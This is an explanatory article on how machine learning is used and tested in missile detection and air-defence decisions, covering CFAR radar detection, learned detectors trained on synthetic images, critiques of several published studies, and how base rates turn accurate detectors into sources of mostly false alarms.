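# Machine learning for missile detection and air-defence decisions: how it is tested and controlled

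## How does air defence work, and where is machine learning used in it?

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles and stopping them before they do harm. It connects sensors (mostly radars and infrared cameras), command posts and weapons in one network, and the people who run that network usually have minutes to act, sometimes seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US military fielded two systems in the 1980s, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Both used expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists.

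In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, such as radar recordings labelled "missile" or "bird", instead of writing the rule themselves. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can pick up patterns too faint or complex for anyone to write into a rule. However, people can't simply read the learned rule from the program, and its performance depends heavily on the examples.

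### One cruise missile, seven steps

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. It flies low, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a radar on the ground until it is close. A standard approximation for the distance to the radar horizon, in kilometres, is 4.1 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres. For a radar on a 30-metre mast and a missile flying at 90 metres, that gives roughly 60 km. At 800 km/h, the missile covers this distance in about four and a half minutes, and the defence has to complete all the steps described below in that time.

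According to a study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for the US Congress, radar range affects how well such a defence works more than any other factor does. Breaking Defense's *Costs of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021) reports that a radar ring around the contiguous United States would need about 150 ground sites, or 23 continuous orbits of high-altitude drones, to detect a missile flying at 300 feet.

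**Detection** turns a raw signal, either radar echoes or the brightness of pixels in an infrared image, into reports that something is at a particular range and bearing at a particular moment. Conventional processing removes echoes from stationary objects, divides the remaining space into small cells and reports any cell whose energy exceeds a threshold. A learned detector may find a weak target that the threshold would miss, because it uses the shape of the signal as well as its strength.

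Two numbers describe a detector's performance. The *probability of detection* is the share of real threats that it reports. The *false-alarm rate* is how often it reports a threat where there is none. Lowering the threshold for reporting a threat raises both. The false-alarm rate means little without its unit. For example, a hypothetical radar that examines a million cells every ten seconds, with one false alarm per million cells, produces on average one false alarm per sweep, or 360 an hour.

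**Tracking.** A *track* is a series of detections that the system attributes to one moving object, with an estimate of the object's position, course and speed. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American military's doctrine on the subject, does not specify whether a machine or a human operator evaluates the detections that become a track. (The doctrine has a newer edition, dated 6 April 2023 according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) A typical fixed rule opens a track after, say, three detections in five sweeps, which discards most of the 360 stray reports. A filter then predicts where the object should be next, compares the prediction with the new detection, and corrects the estimate by weighting the two according to their reliability. Tracking is harder when two objects fly close together,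 because the software may attach a detection to the wrong one. Learned models may help in such cases, and with objects that manoeuvre in ways the filter's equations do not account for.

**Identification** uses an object's track, any reply from its transponder, flight plans and the rules of the airspace to give the object a label such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The Joint Chiefs distinguish positive identification, which is based on physical evidence such as a coded transponder reply or a visual sighting, from procedural identification, which is based on behaviour. Under procedural identification, an aircraft that keeps to the agreed corridor, height and time counts as friendly, and one that does not may count as hostile. A logic tree combines the evidence. Machine learning may add a classifier that compares an object's radar signature or the way it flies with those of known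 types.

Identifying the target is probably the step with the least time to spare when a cruise missile is flying over a populated country. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* explains that defenders must positively identify a target before they shoot because many civilian aircraft are in the sky, and any delay uses up scarce time. Even advanced battle-management software might struggle to respond fast enough, in the CBO's view. Automation saves time, but it carries risks that soldiers knew about long before machine learning. Some systems, including Patriot and Aegis, can assign identities without a person, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or an enemy aircraft being identified as friendly. They also accept that a commander facing many simultaneous attackers may have to settle for less certain identification, and a higher risk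 of hitting friendly forces, so that no missile gets through. A good classifier would make this trade-off less severe but would not remove it.

**Threat evaluation** takes labelled tracks and a list of the places the defenders must protect, and ranks the tracks by danger. The usual rules calculate how soon each object could reach a defended place and how near its present course will take it. Commanders decide in advance how much each place matters. A learned model may predict where a missile is heading from the early part of its flight, or recognise that several tracks belong to one coordinated raid.

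**Weapon assignment.** This step uses the ranking, along with the position and stock of each defensive weapon, to decide which launcher should fire at which missile. The fixed method here is optimisation. Suppose that two missiles, A and B, are coming, and that the defenders have two interceptors, each with an independent 70% chance of a hit. If they fire one interceptor at each missile, an average of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 missiles get through. If they fire both at A, the average is 0.3 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.09. Splitting the shots is therefore better if the missiles would do equal damage, but firing both at A reduces the expected loss if A would do more than about 3.3 times the damage of B. With dozens of missiles and launchers, there are so many possible pairings that a learned model may find a good set faster than an exact search. People still supply the damage figures, and the quality of the result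 depends on the accuracy of those figures and of the 70% estimate.

Together these two steps go by the name *threat evaluation and weapon assignment*.

**Engagement.** Once a weapon has been paired with the target and permission to fire has been given, the unit launches an interceptor. Under US doctrine, a unit with commit authority may prepare to fire, for instance by pointing a fire-control radar at the missile, but it needs separate engagement authority to shoot. This applies even when the same unit holds both. After launch, long-established guidance laws steer the interceptor by constant small corrections. Machine learning may help its seeker, the sensor in the nose, distinguish the target from clutter or decoys.

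**Assessment** uses sensor data from the moments after the intercept to judge whether the missile is destroyed, damaged or still coming. Simple rules check whether the track continues and whether one object has become a cloud of fragments. A learned classifier may classify ambiguous debris better. A missile wrongly judged destroyed gets through, and firing again at one wrongly judged to be still coming uses an interceptor that the defenders may need a minute later.

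People can be involved at different steps in this chain. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, though the seconds remaining limit how much control that person has. The terms apply to individual steps, so one battery may identify tracks automatically but wait for an officer's approval before it fires. A later section covers what militaries and states require, by policy and law, at the moment of firing.

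### Three uses that headlines run together

"AI for missile defence" can mean a sensor that detects a missile, an aircraft that reacts to a warning, or software that advises a commander. These systems fail in different ways, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

In sensing, machine learning is used for detection and tracking. On 23 September 2025, the US Space Force accepted for operations a second version of FORGE, a ground system that processes data from US missile-warning satellites. In *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025), an executive of the contractor SciTec credits machine learning, along with image processing and signal detection, with a dramatic rise in sensitivity. He gives no figures, and greater sensitivity alone would be weak evidence of better software, since lowering the detection threshold also produces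 it. The new software uses data from existing sensors, but the Pentagon is also looking for new ones. *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a request for commercially derived sensors, for satellites or interceptors, that can track hypersonic and ballistic missiles and tell real threats from decoys.

An aircraft targeted by a missile has its own defensive equipment, which links warning receivers to countermeasures such as flares and electronic jamming. On some modern aircraft, a computer already runs the whole sequence. A learned controller could also choose the manoeuvre. Test flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly, are relevant to this use. The difficulty is controlling one aircraft quickly, with little time for anyone to approve its actions.

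Software that advises a commander covers the middle of the chain, from identification to weapon assignment. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such products AI-enabled decision support systems. In their example, the software shows a tactical air defender which airborne objects might be threats and which friendly units are available to intercept them. It may then draft and send the assignment message. The advice is often a *course of action*, a proposed plan for which forces do what, and when. Unlike a detector's report, which is either right or wrong about a missile, a plan can be bad even when its data are perfect.

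### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Testers cannot fire real cruise missiles at a city to check the software, so most tests use a substitute for some part of the encounter. Militaries sort these tests into three kinds.

- In a *live* simulation, real people operate real equipment. A radar crew might track a target drone that flies the profile of a cruise missile, without a warhead.
- In a *virtual* simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. The same crew sits at consoles in a training centre, and a computer generates every track on the screens.
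- In a *constructive* simulation, everything is simulated, the crew included. A computer can run the raid ten thousand times overnight with different weather, numbers and routes.

Live tests involve real physical conditions and real stress on the crew, but they are expensive and few are run. Constructive simulations, which model the operator as well as the missile and the radar, produce many results, but all of them depend on how accurate those models are. Virtual tests, in which a real crew uses simulated equipment, can show whether the crew notices a wrong alert, provided the false tracks look like the ones a real radar produces.

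Many tests mix live and simulated elements. For example, a pilot flying a real aircraft may receive a warning of a missile that exists only in a computer, which makes the flight live and the threat constructive. Such a test can show that the aircraft manoeuvres as intended after a warning, but not that the warning sensor would have detected a real missile. When a test is reported as a success, it therefore helps to check which parts of the encounter were artificial.

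### What one military now asks for

In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military, invited companies to propose software for missile and space threats by 24 September. According to DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, information is scattered across many sources, and existing tools do poorly at telling closely spaced objects apart, following emerging threats and keeping their models of those threats current.

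DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account. The software should send this account to displays for people and, through direct machine connections, to automated command systems. Alerts must include a confidence score, and the software must show its reasoning and the sources of its data. A score of 0.9 is useful only if about nine in ten alerts with that score turn out to be right, a property called *calibration*.

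DIU allows at most five seconds between data reaching the software and being displayed, and would prefer two. In five seconds, a cruise missile at 800 km/h covers about 1.1 km, which is probably acceptable to a defender, but a ballistic warhead at 7 km a second covers 35 km. The limit excludes the sensor's own delay and the time a person needs to read the alert. The software normally receives 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, with bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Vendors can distinguish themselves by staying under two seconds during such a burst, when an attack would presumably be under way.

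DIU also leaves the degree of human control open. The alerts are to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The same alert might wait for an analyst's approval in one command post and trigger the next step automatically in another. The three workflows need different evidence, because an error that an analyst would catch in the first workflow would go uncorrected in an automated one.

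DIU asks for "open standards", which is a weaker requirement than open source, the term used in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Outsiders can connect to a system that uses open standards without being able to inspect its code, but DIU also requires documentation that lets the government evaluate the algorithms, the models, and the training and test data.

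The public text specifies the delay to the second but gives no accuracy figures, such as a minimum probability of detection or a maximum false-alarm rate. Proof that a model performs on representative operational test cases would set a bid apart but is not required. Stricter figures may exist in classified annexes or later contracts. Still, vendors are to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment. A prototype that the government judges successful can lead to a production contract without further competition, so the definition of "successful" matters a great deal.

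At that point the buyer needs *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use under stated conditions. For DIU's software, the stated use might be to alert an analyst who checks every report before anyone acts on it, and the stated conditions would include the sensors, the types of missile, the amount of civilian traffic and the load on the network. Evidence that justifies confidence in that use would not justify confidence in the automated workflow, where no analyst checks for false alerts before the next step in the chain.

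## How does a learned detector find a missile in sensor data?

A radar receiver picks up energy even when the sky is empty. Its own electronics produce random noise, and rain, waves and hillsides return echoes that engineers call clutter. To pick out a target from this background, the classical detector reports any cell whose energy exceeds a threshold. An infrared sensor can apply the same test to the brightness of each pixel. Choosing the threshold is hard because noise and clutter change with the weather and the direction the sensor points. A threshold that suits a dry morning may produce thousands of false reports in rain.

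### A threshold that follows the noise

Radars commonly deal with this through *constant false-alarm rate* (CFAR) detection, which sets a separate threshold for every cell from the cells around it. In the simplest version, cell averaging, the processor averages the power in N reference cells near the cell under test and multiplies that average by a factor α. It skips the cells immediately next to the one under test. As TU Berlin's *CFAR Detection* explains, energy from a real target would otherwise leak into the reference cells and inflate the noise estimate. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, gives the factor as

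α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

where P is the false-alarm probability per cell that the designer accepts. For N = 16 and P = 10^−6, the term P^(−1/16) equals 10^0.375, or about 2.37, so α is 16 × 1.37, or about 22. The detector reports a cell only if its power is at least 22 times the average of the reference cells. On the hypothetical radar from the previous section, with a million cells per sweep, this setting produces one false report per sweep on average.

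The formula holds if the power in every noise-only cell is an independent draw from one exponential distribution with mean μ, as Purdue University's *Session 33* assumes. According to MathWorks, that distribution arises when the detector squares the amplitude of complex Gaussian noise, which is a fair model of the noise from a receiver's own electronics. The chance that a draw exceeds a level t is e^(−t/μ). The level t is also random because it is α times the average power of N noisy cells. Averaging the chance over the possible values of t gives the false-alarm probability P = (1 + α/N)^(−N), and solving for α gives the rule above. P does not depend on μ, so it stays the same however strong the noise is.

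If the processor knew the noise level exactly, a factor of 13.8 would be enough. It needs a factor of 22 because it estimates the noise from only 16 cells, and this higher factor makes weak targets harder to detect. Levanon, in *Radar Principles*, notes that this loss shrinks as the reference window grows. With 64 cells the factor is 15.4, although a wider window is more likely to include a coastline or another aircraft.

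The same mathematics gives the probability of detection. Suppose a missile's echo is on average 20 times as strong as the noise, and its strength varies from sweep to sweep according to an exponential distribution. With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of P = 10^−6, the radar detects the missile in about 36% of sweeps. Raising the false-alarm probability to 10^−4 increases this to 56%, but also produces a hundred times as many false alarms.

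This holds only while the reference cells resemble the cell under test. Suppose a small rain shower fills the cell under test but none of its reference cells, and makes the background there four times as strong. The false-alarm probability in that cell then rises from one in a million to about nine in a thousand. The detector can also miss a target when a strong echo from a second object falls among the reference cells and raises the threshold, which hides a weaker target nearby. Engineers understand both failures well because they can calculate them.

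### From labelled images to a track

A learned detector still compares a score with a threshold, but it computes the score differently. For example, the detector might process images from an infrared camera that watches part of the sky.

Training starts with labelled images. For each image, a person or a program records the kind of object present and the position and size of a box around it. The images also need to include objects the detector should ignore, such as birds. Without them, the network can reach a low error in training by treating anything small and warm as a missile.

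The images go into a *convolutional neural network*, which moves small grids of weights, called kernels, across each image. At every position, a 3 × 3 kernel multiplies nine pixel values by its nine weights and adds up the results. A kernel with a large positive weight in the middle and negative weights around it gives a high value wherever one pixel is brighter than its neighbours, which is close to what the cell-averaging rule measures. The training program sets the weights by changing each one slightly after every batch of images, in the direction that brings the output closer to the labels. Later layers apply their kernels to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns such as a ring or a streak.

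The network outputs a list of candidate boxes. YOLO ("you only look once") is a widely used family of networks that locate and classify objects in a single pass. *Deep Learning Object Detection Approaches to Signal Identification* (2022), which applies the YOLOv5 version to pictures of radio signals, lists the outputs as the boxes, a probability for each class, and an "objectness" score for whether a box contains anything. Software typically multiplies the class probability by the objectness score, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a missile probability of 0.8 scores 0.72. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and discards any that overlap it heavily.

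The detector then compares each box's score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the box with a score of 0.72 counts as a detection. As in the classical detector, lowering the threshold finds more missiles but also mistakes more birds for missiles. Nothing in the procedure so far guarantees that the scores are calibrated, so 0.72 may not mean a 72% chance that the detection is correct.

Finally, the software links detections in successive frames into a track, which removes many errors. If a false box appeared at one spot in 1% of frames, independently each time, a rule requiring three detections in five frames would accept it in about one of every 100,000 sets of five frames. But a learned detector's errors are often not independent. A street lamp that resembles a missile in one frame probably resembles one in the next, so linking the detections produces a steady false track. Motion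 can help to distinguish the lamp from a missile. *Real Time Detection for Small UAVs* describes a system that detects small drones by combining a modified YOLOv5 with motion detection over several frames, since a drone a few pixels wide has little shape to recognise.

### Why the false-alarm rate becomes harder to predict

The cell-averaging rule uses only each cell's value and the average of the cells around it. A trained network can also use the object's outline, how it moves and where it appears, for example above a runway or beside a power line. This extra information is the main reason to use a network, but no formula links the network's threshold to a false-alarm rate. Diskin, Okun and Wiesel (2022) write in *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* that learned detectors are usually accurate and need little computation to run, but lack the constant false-alarm rate that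 many applications require.

*CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same group, explains why, using a list of measurements that contains either pure noise or noise plus a constant signal, where the strength of the noise is unknown. A detector could add up the measurements, square the sum and compare it with a threshold. If that threshold gives a false alarm in 0.1% of noise-only cases, doubling the amplitude of the noise raises the rate to 10%. The classical solution divides the squared sum by the total energy of the measurements. Doubling the noise then increases both by the same factor, so the false-alarm rate does not change.

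Ordinary training does not generally lead to that solution, because it minimises the average error over examples at all noise levels together. Diskin and colleagues prove that, with many measurements and a weak signal, the detector that minimises this error computes the classical score plus a term that depends on the noise level. A single threshold therefore gives different false-alarm rates at different noise levels, even if the network has learned its task perfectly.

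They address this by adding a penalty during training. The program generates many noise-only examples at each noise level, compares the distributions of their scores, and raises the training error when the distributions differ. This makes the false-alarm rate nearly constant across noise levels, and the designer can choose how much accuracy to give up for it. However, the penalty only covers the kinds of noise that the designer thought to include.

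For most learned detectors, engineers have to measure the false-alarm rate by counting false alarms. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million cells, they need to test about three million independent noise-only cells, recorded in the conditions where the detector will work, and get no false alarms.

### Why the training missiles are artificial

A network of this kind usually needs thousands of labelled examples, and few developers have that many for missiles. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes military datasets as often small and sensitive, because they show rare events or restricted equipment. In *Simulating the Skies*, Grimes, Green and colleagues (2025) explain that an American radar recording of a real enemy launch or flight captures one event, and that warning satellites may get only a brief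 thermal signature of a new weapon. They add that an adversary can modify a drone within weeks, while official American approval of a new threat model takes months.

Simulation removes the work of labelling data by hand, because a program that places a missile in an artificial scene can use the missile's position to write the label itself. It can also show the same missile from many angles. Grimes and colleagues call simulations a largely untapped source of labelled data. They work for a defence contractor that builds such simulations and so have an interest in promoting them, but they are clearly right that simulations can supply labels.

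It is harder to tell whether synthetic images resemble what a sensor would record. The traditional method renders detailed 3D models with controlled lighting, background and camera position. A newer one uses generative models, which produce images from a text description. In both cases, the network also learns the errors in the simulated images. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two comparisons in which networks trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion did worse than networks trained on real ones. Those comparisons used everyday images, which were common in the generator's training data. Ultraviolet images of missile plumes are probably harder to generate accurately.

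### Rendered plumes in the ultraviolet

An older study shows the whole method on a small scale. In *YOLOv5-based Passive Missile Detection using simulated Solar Blind Ultraviolet Signatures*, Nasir, Liaquat and colleagues (2024) wanted to warn pilots of heat-seeking missiles. These emit no radio waves, so an aircraft's radar warning receiver does not pick them up. Their exhaust emits ultraviolet light, including in a band between about 240 and 280 nanometres where the ozone layer absorbs sunlight. A camera below the ozone layer that is sensitive only to this "solar-blind" band records the plume as a bright spot on a dark background. Military Periscope's *AN/AAR-60 missile launch detection system (MILDS)* describes an existing solar-blind warning sensor for helicopters and large aircraft, and the study added a neural network to this approach.

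Its abstract reports effective detection but gives no numbers. Those are in an earlier master's thesis on what appears to be the same system, Nasir's *Passive Missile Detection System for Aerial Platform* (2022). Nasir had no solar-blind camera and could not fire missiles. Public videos of launches were in visible light, and none came from a camera on the aircraft under attack. She therefore rendered about 1,500 frames in Blender, a free 3D program, and used 60% for training and 40% for validation.

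The scenes included a missile flying away, one approaching from behind and one chasing a different aircraft. An approaching missile appears as a ring, because its body hides the centre of the plume. One scene put the aircraft above high-voltage power lines, whose faint electrical discharge emits in the same band. The network learned three classes: plume, ring-shaped plume and discharge. A separate program then measured the plume's area and compared it every ten frames. It treated a growing plume as an approaching missile and used the speed of growth to distinguish missiles from other aircraft.

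After 100 passes through the training data, precision and recall both reached 85 to 90%. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the machine-learning term for the probability of detection. Nasir mistakes a final training loss of about 2% for a very low share of missed objects, but the loss is the quantity that training minimises, not a count of errors.

These results show that the network could usually tell plumes from power lines in Blender animations, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on real missiles. Neighbouring frames of one animation look almost the same. If such frames went into both the training and validation data, the validation partly tested the network on near-copies of images it had already learned from. Nasir lists physical models of combustion and of scattering by particles as future work, so the rendered plumes used neither.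 Estimating the missile's range was also left until a real sensor was available. YOLOv5 is now several generations old, but training a newer network on the same 1,500 frames would not solve these problems.

### Eighteen simulated raids

Volkov, Brechka and three colleagues at the Ivan Kozhedub Kharkiv National Air Force University in Ukraine made more ambitious claims in July 2026. *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response* combines a review of air defence in five countries with simulations of 18 threat scenarios with varying visibility, noise and electronic interference. Convolutional networks recognise objects in optical and thermal images. A second model then combines radar, infrared and satellite data to classify the threat.

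For that second model they compared two methods built from decision trees, which are chains of simple tests on properties such as speed or heat. A random forest trains many trees separately and takes a majority vote. XGBoost adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors.

Volkov and colleagues report an average accuracy of 92.8% for the convolutional networks, 90.4% for the random forest and 93.8% for XGBoost. They also report a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The networks' accuracy was up to 94.3% in standard weather and fell to 86.7% in fog and rain. In 15 of the 18 simulated attacks, the system detected the preparations in time and kept the attacker from its target. Volkov and colleagues conclude that AI integration is highly effective, but say that the work involved no combat testing.

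The training data are a poor match for the task. Besides unspecified synthetic data, the paper names two public collections of photographs taken from above, DOTA and UCAS-AOD. DOTA's 15 object classes include ships, bridges and tennis courts but no missiles. An air-defence camera on the ground points up at a small object against the sky, so its images show a different side of an aircraft and a different background. The photographs also lack the radar and infrared measurements that XGBoost needs. Those presumably came from the simulation, but the paper does not explain how the researchers generated them. An accuracy of 93.8% on such data could reflect the simulator's design more than the system's ability to detect real missiles.

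The 5.6% false-alarm rate has no stated denominator, so it could mean several things. If it is the share of alarms that are false, about 17 in every 18 alarms are real. If it is the share of processed images that produce a false alarm, then at the reported 240 milliseconds per query the software would process 15,000 images an hour and raise 840 false alarms. If it is the share of harmless objects that the system labels as threats, the number of false alarms depends on how many harmless objects are in the sky, as the next section explains.

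The two models had different inputs and different tasks, so the small gap between 92.8% and 93.8% does not show that XGBoost is the better classifier. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the convolutional networks did better, with 0.91 against 0.86 to 0.89 for the tree-based models.

The drop in fog and rain is perhaps the most useful result in the paper. Seven or eight points may sound modest, but the share of wrong answers rose from 5.7% to 13.3%, more than double. Volkov and colleagues say that retraining on new samples then maintained an average accuracy of 91.5%. An average over which conditions? If it gives clear and bad weather equal weight, the same average before retraining was already 90.5%, and retraining gained a single point. If it covers bad weather only, the gain was nearly five. (A later section deals with why accuracy falls in new conditions at all.)

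A standard 95% confidence interval for 15 successes in 18 attacks runs from about 61% to 94%, and even that assumes the scenarios, which the researchers built themselves, are a random sample of real attacks. The reported gain of 12 to 15% in the probability of interception lacks a baseline. Starting from 70%, a 12% gain could mean 78% if it is relative or 82% if it is in percentage points. The simulations also did not measure how often the system would mistake a civilian aircraft for a threat. I think this is the most serious omission for a system meant to protect power stations and airfields in a country with civilian air traffic, and the paper itself lists it among its limitations.

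### Synthetic training, real test images

A better design is to train on synthetic data and test on real recordings. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, did this for synthetic-aperture radar, which builds up a detailed image of the ground from a moving platform. One simulator cannot represent everything, so they used two with different simplifications. The first describes an object as a set of points that reflect strongly, and the second traces individual rays. A network trained on images from both correctly identified almost 88% of the objects in MSTAR, a standard set of real radar measurements. This is good evidence that training on simulated radar data can work for a real sensor. But MSTAR shows military vehicles on the ground, so the result may not hold for a fast object in the air.

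*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test for flying objects. The team wanted to detect drones from the ground with a thermal camera but had few real images for training. They used a generative model to produce 1,362 backgrounds that look like thermal images, based on descriptions of photographs from the web. They then used Blender to place up to three drones in each scene at random positions and angles, and added blur and noise to some of the images. This gave 20,000 images with 29,945 labelled drones.

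The team trained three types of detector, including the much newer YOLOv13. In one arrangement, a detector trained first on the 20,000 synthetic images and then on 100 real ones. Another used only the 100 real images, and a third added photographs of birds, which resemble drones in size and outline. The team tested all the detectors on about 3,000 real thermal images.

Detectors trained only on synthetic images did poorly on real ones. Adding even a small number of real images improved them substantially, and synthetic images were a useful supplement to the real ones. The bird photographs helped some versions of one detector. A detector trained on both birds and drones performed best overall, but its lead was small, and Liiv and colleagues advise caution about it.

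Part of the gap may arise because the simulation made drones glow more strongly against darker backgrounds, so that they always stood out. Real drones often have weak thermal contrast, and those are the cases in which a detector is most needed. The team also acknowledges that its images are not physically accurate thermal renderings.

The 100 real training images and the 3,000 test images came from the same six public datasets, so the result does not show how well the detectors would work with an unfamiliar camera. The images also showed drones rather than missiles, which fly faster and have a hot exhaust. The finding about real images probably still applies to missiles, because it stems from the difference between rendered images and those from a physical sensor. A developer who starts with synthetic missile images will probably need some recordings from the actual sensor for training, and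 a separate, larger set for testing.

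## Why can an accurate detector still give mostly false alarms?

On an ordinary day, almost everything in the sky is harmless. Even an accurate detector will sometimes mistake an airliner, a bird or a patch of weather for a missile, and these false alarms can easily outnumber the missiles it finds.

In a hypothetical sky with 1,000 tracks, two are missiles. A detector that reports 93% of missiles and wrongly reports 5.6% of harmless tracks would report, on average, 0.93 × 2 = 1.86 missiles and 0.056 × 998 = 55.9 harmless objects. Fewer than two of its about 58 alarms would be real, a precision of about 3%.

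Treating the 5.6% from the simulation by Volkov and colleagues as a share of harmless tracks is an assumption. The 93% is also an assumption, because their figures near that value measure how often a model classifies objects correctly, not the share of missiles it finds.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the general result. Let D be the probability of detection, F the false-alarm rate per harmless track, and b the base rate, which is the share of all tracks that are missiles. Missiles that trigger an alarm make up a share bD of all tracks, and harmless objects that trigger one make up a share (1 − b)F. The precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

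precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a given track was a missile were 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. An alarm multiplies these odds by D/F, here 0.93/0.056 = 16.6, to give about 1 to 30. The alarm makes a missile much more likely, but the track is still probably harmless because the odds were so low to begin with. If there is no alarm, the chance that the track is a missile falls to about one in 6,700.

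Finding every missile would barely raise the precision, to 3.5%, if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. For a precision of 50%, true and false alarms must be equally common, so the false-alarm rate F has to fall to 0.93 × 2/998, or about 0.19%, a thirtieth of the original rate. A precision of 90% needs a rate of about 0.02%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate also limits the performance of software that looks for intruders in computer systems, and that the required rate may be unattainable in some cases.

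### A test set half full of missiles

When the same detector is tested on 500 missiles and 500 harmless tracks, it reports 465 of the missiles and 28 of the harmless tracks, so its precision is 94%. Its precision is higher than in the first example only because the base rate has risen from 0.2% to 50%.

It makes sense to put many missiles in a test set, because testing on only two would provide almost no information about the probability of detection. D and F measured on a test set with many missiles can carry over to real use if the missiles and harmless objects resemble the real ones, but precision can't. For example, the precision that Nasir measured on rendered plumes applies only to her mixture of plumes and power lines.

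Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. In the sky with two missiles, the detector classifies 94.4% of tracks correctly, while a program that never raises an alarm classifies 99.8% correctly.

The balanced test also contains too few harmless tracks. If an improved detector raised no false alarms on the 500, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.6%. At 0.6%, with the same probability of detection, its precision in the sky with two missiles would be 24%. To show that the rate is below 0.19%, testers would need about 1,600 independent harmless tracks with no false alarms.

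A network trained on equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects can overstate the probability of a missile when missiles are rare. If it is well calibrated for its training set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an object in that set is a missile. Where only two tracks in 1,000 are missiles, the same score means odds of 9 to 499, a probability of less than 2%. Engineers can correct the score with Bayes' rule if they know how common missiles are both in the training set and in operation, but an operator who sees only "0.9" can't make that correction.

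### Per cell, per track and per hour

The radar from the earlier sections has a million cells, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a false alarm per sweep. It therefore averages one false alarm per ten-second sweep, or 360 an hour. If the cells are independent, about 37% of sweeps have no false alarms and about 26% have two or more.

The number of false alarms depends on how many tests a system makes as well as its error rate per test. The radar tests 360 million cells an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million per cell produces about 360 false alarms. If 1,000 new tracks appear in that hour and the software judges each once, it raises only about 56, even though its rate of 5.6% per harmless track is 56,000 times higher.

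A false-alarm rate per track is also incomplete unless it comes with the number of times the software judges each track, because a published "5.6%" could be the chance of error at each judgement or over the whole track. If the software judges every track again at each sweep, with an independent 5.6% chance of error each time, a harmless aircraft that stays in view for ten minutes, or about 60 sweeps, has a 97% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The errors on one aircraft are probably related, so the true figure would be lower.

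The number of alarms per hour matters most to the people at the consoles. Fifty-six an hour is about one every 64 seconds, so a single analyst who needs two minutes to check each one falls behind almost at once. A crew that finds nearly every alarm false may also stop trusting them.

### Looking again

Tracking rules that require several detections in a row reduce false alarms without a better detector. If false detections occur independently in 1% of frames, the probability of one in each of three consecutive frames is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

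This rule also rejects some missiles. If each frame has a 93% chance of showing a missile, again independently, all three frames show it only 80% of the time. A rule that accepts any two detections in three frames finds 98.6% of missiles and accepts noise about three times in 10,000, so it improves on a single frame in both respects. Checking several frames takes longer, however. With a radar that sweeps every ten seconds, 20 seconds pass between the first look and the third, and a cruise missile at 800 km/h covers 4.4 km in that time.

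People who defend computer networks face a similar choice. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting time.

The one-in-a-million figure does not hold for clutter that stays in place, like the street lamp in the previous section. Such objects appear in all three frames, so if they cause a tenth of the false detections, the false-alarm probability is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than if the frames were independent. Adding more frames from the same sensor would hardly reduce it.

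A different kind of sensor helps more. In the example with two missiles, the odds of a missile after the first alarm were about 1 to 30, or a probability of about 3%. If a second detector with the same D and F makes independent errors and also reports the track, the probability rises to 36%, and a third such report raises it to 90%. If the second detector always makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 3%.

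American missile warning has long relied on this principle. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls it "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then track the missile. Something mistaken for a rocket motor in infrared is unlikely to also produce a radar track heading towards North America.

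### Where to set the threshold

Engineers show the trade-off between missed missiles and false alarms with a curve called the *receiver operating characteristic*, which plots the probability of detection against the false-alarm rate. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold, so changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve. A better detector has a higher curve, meaning that it detects more missiles at the same false-alarm rate.

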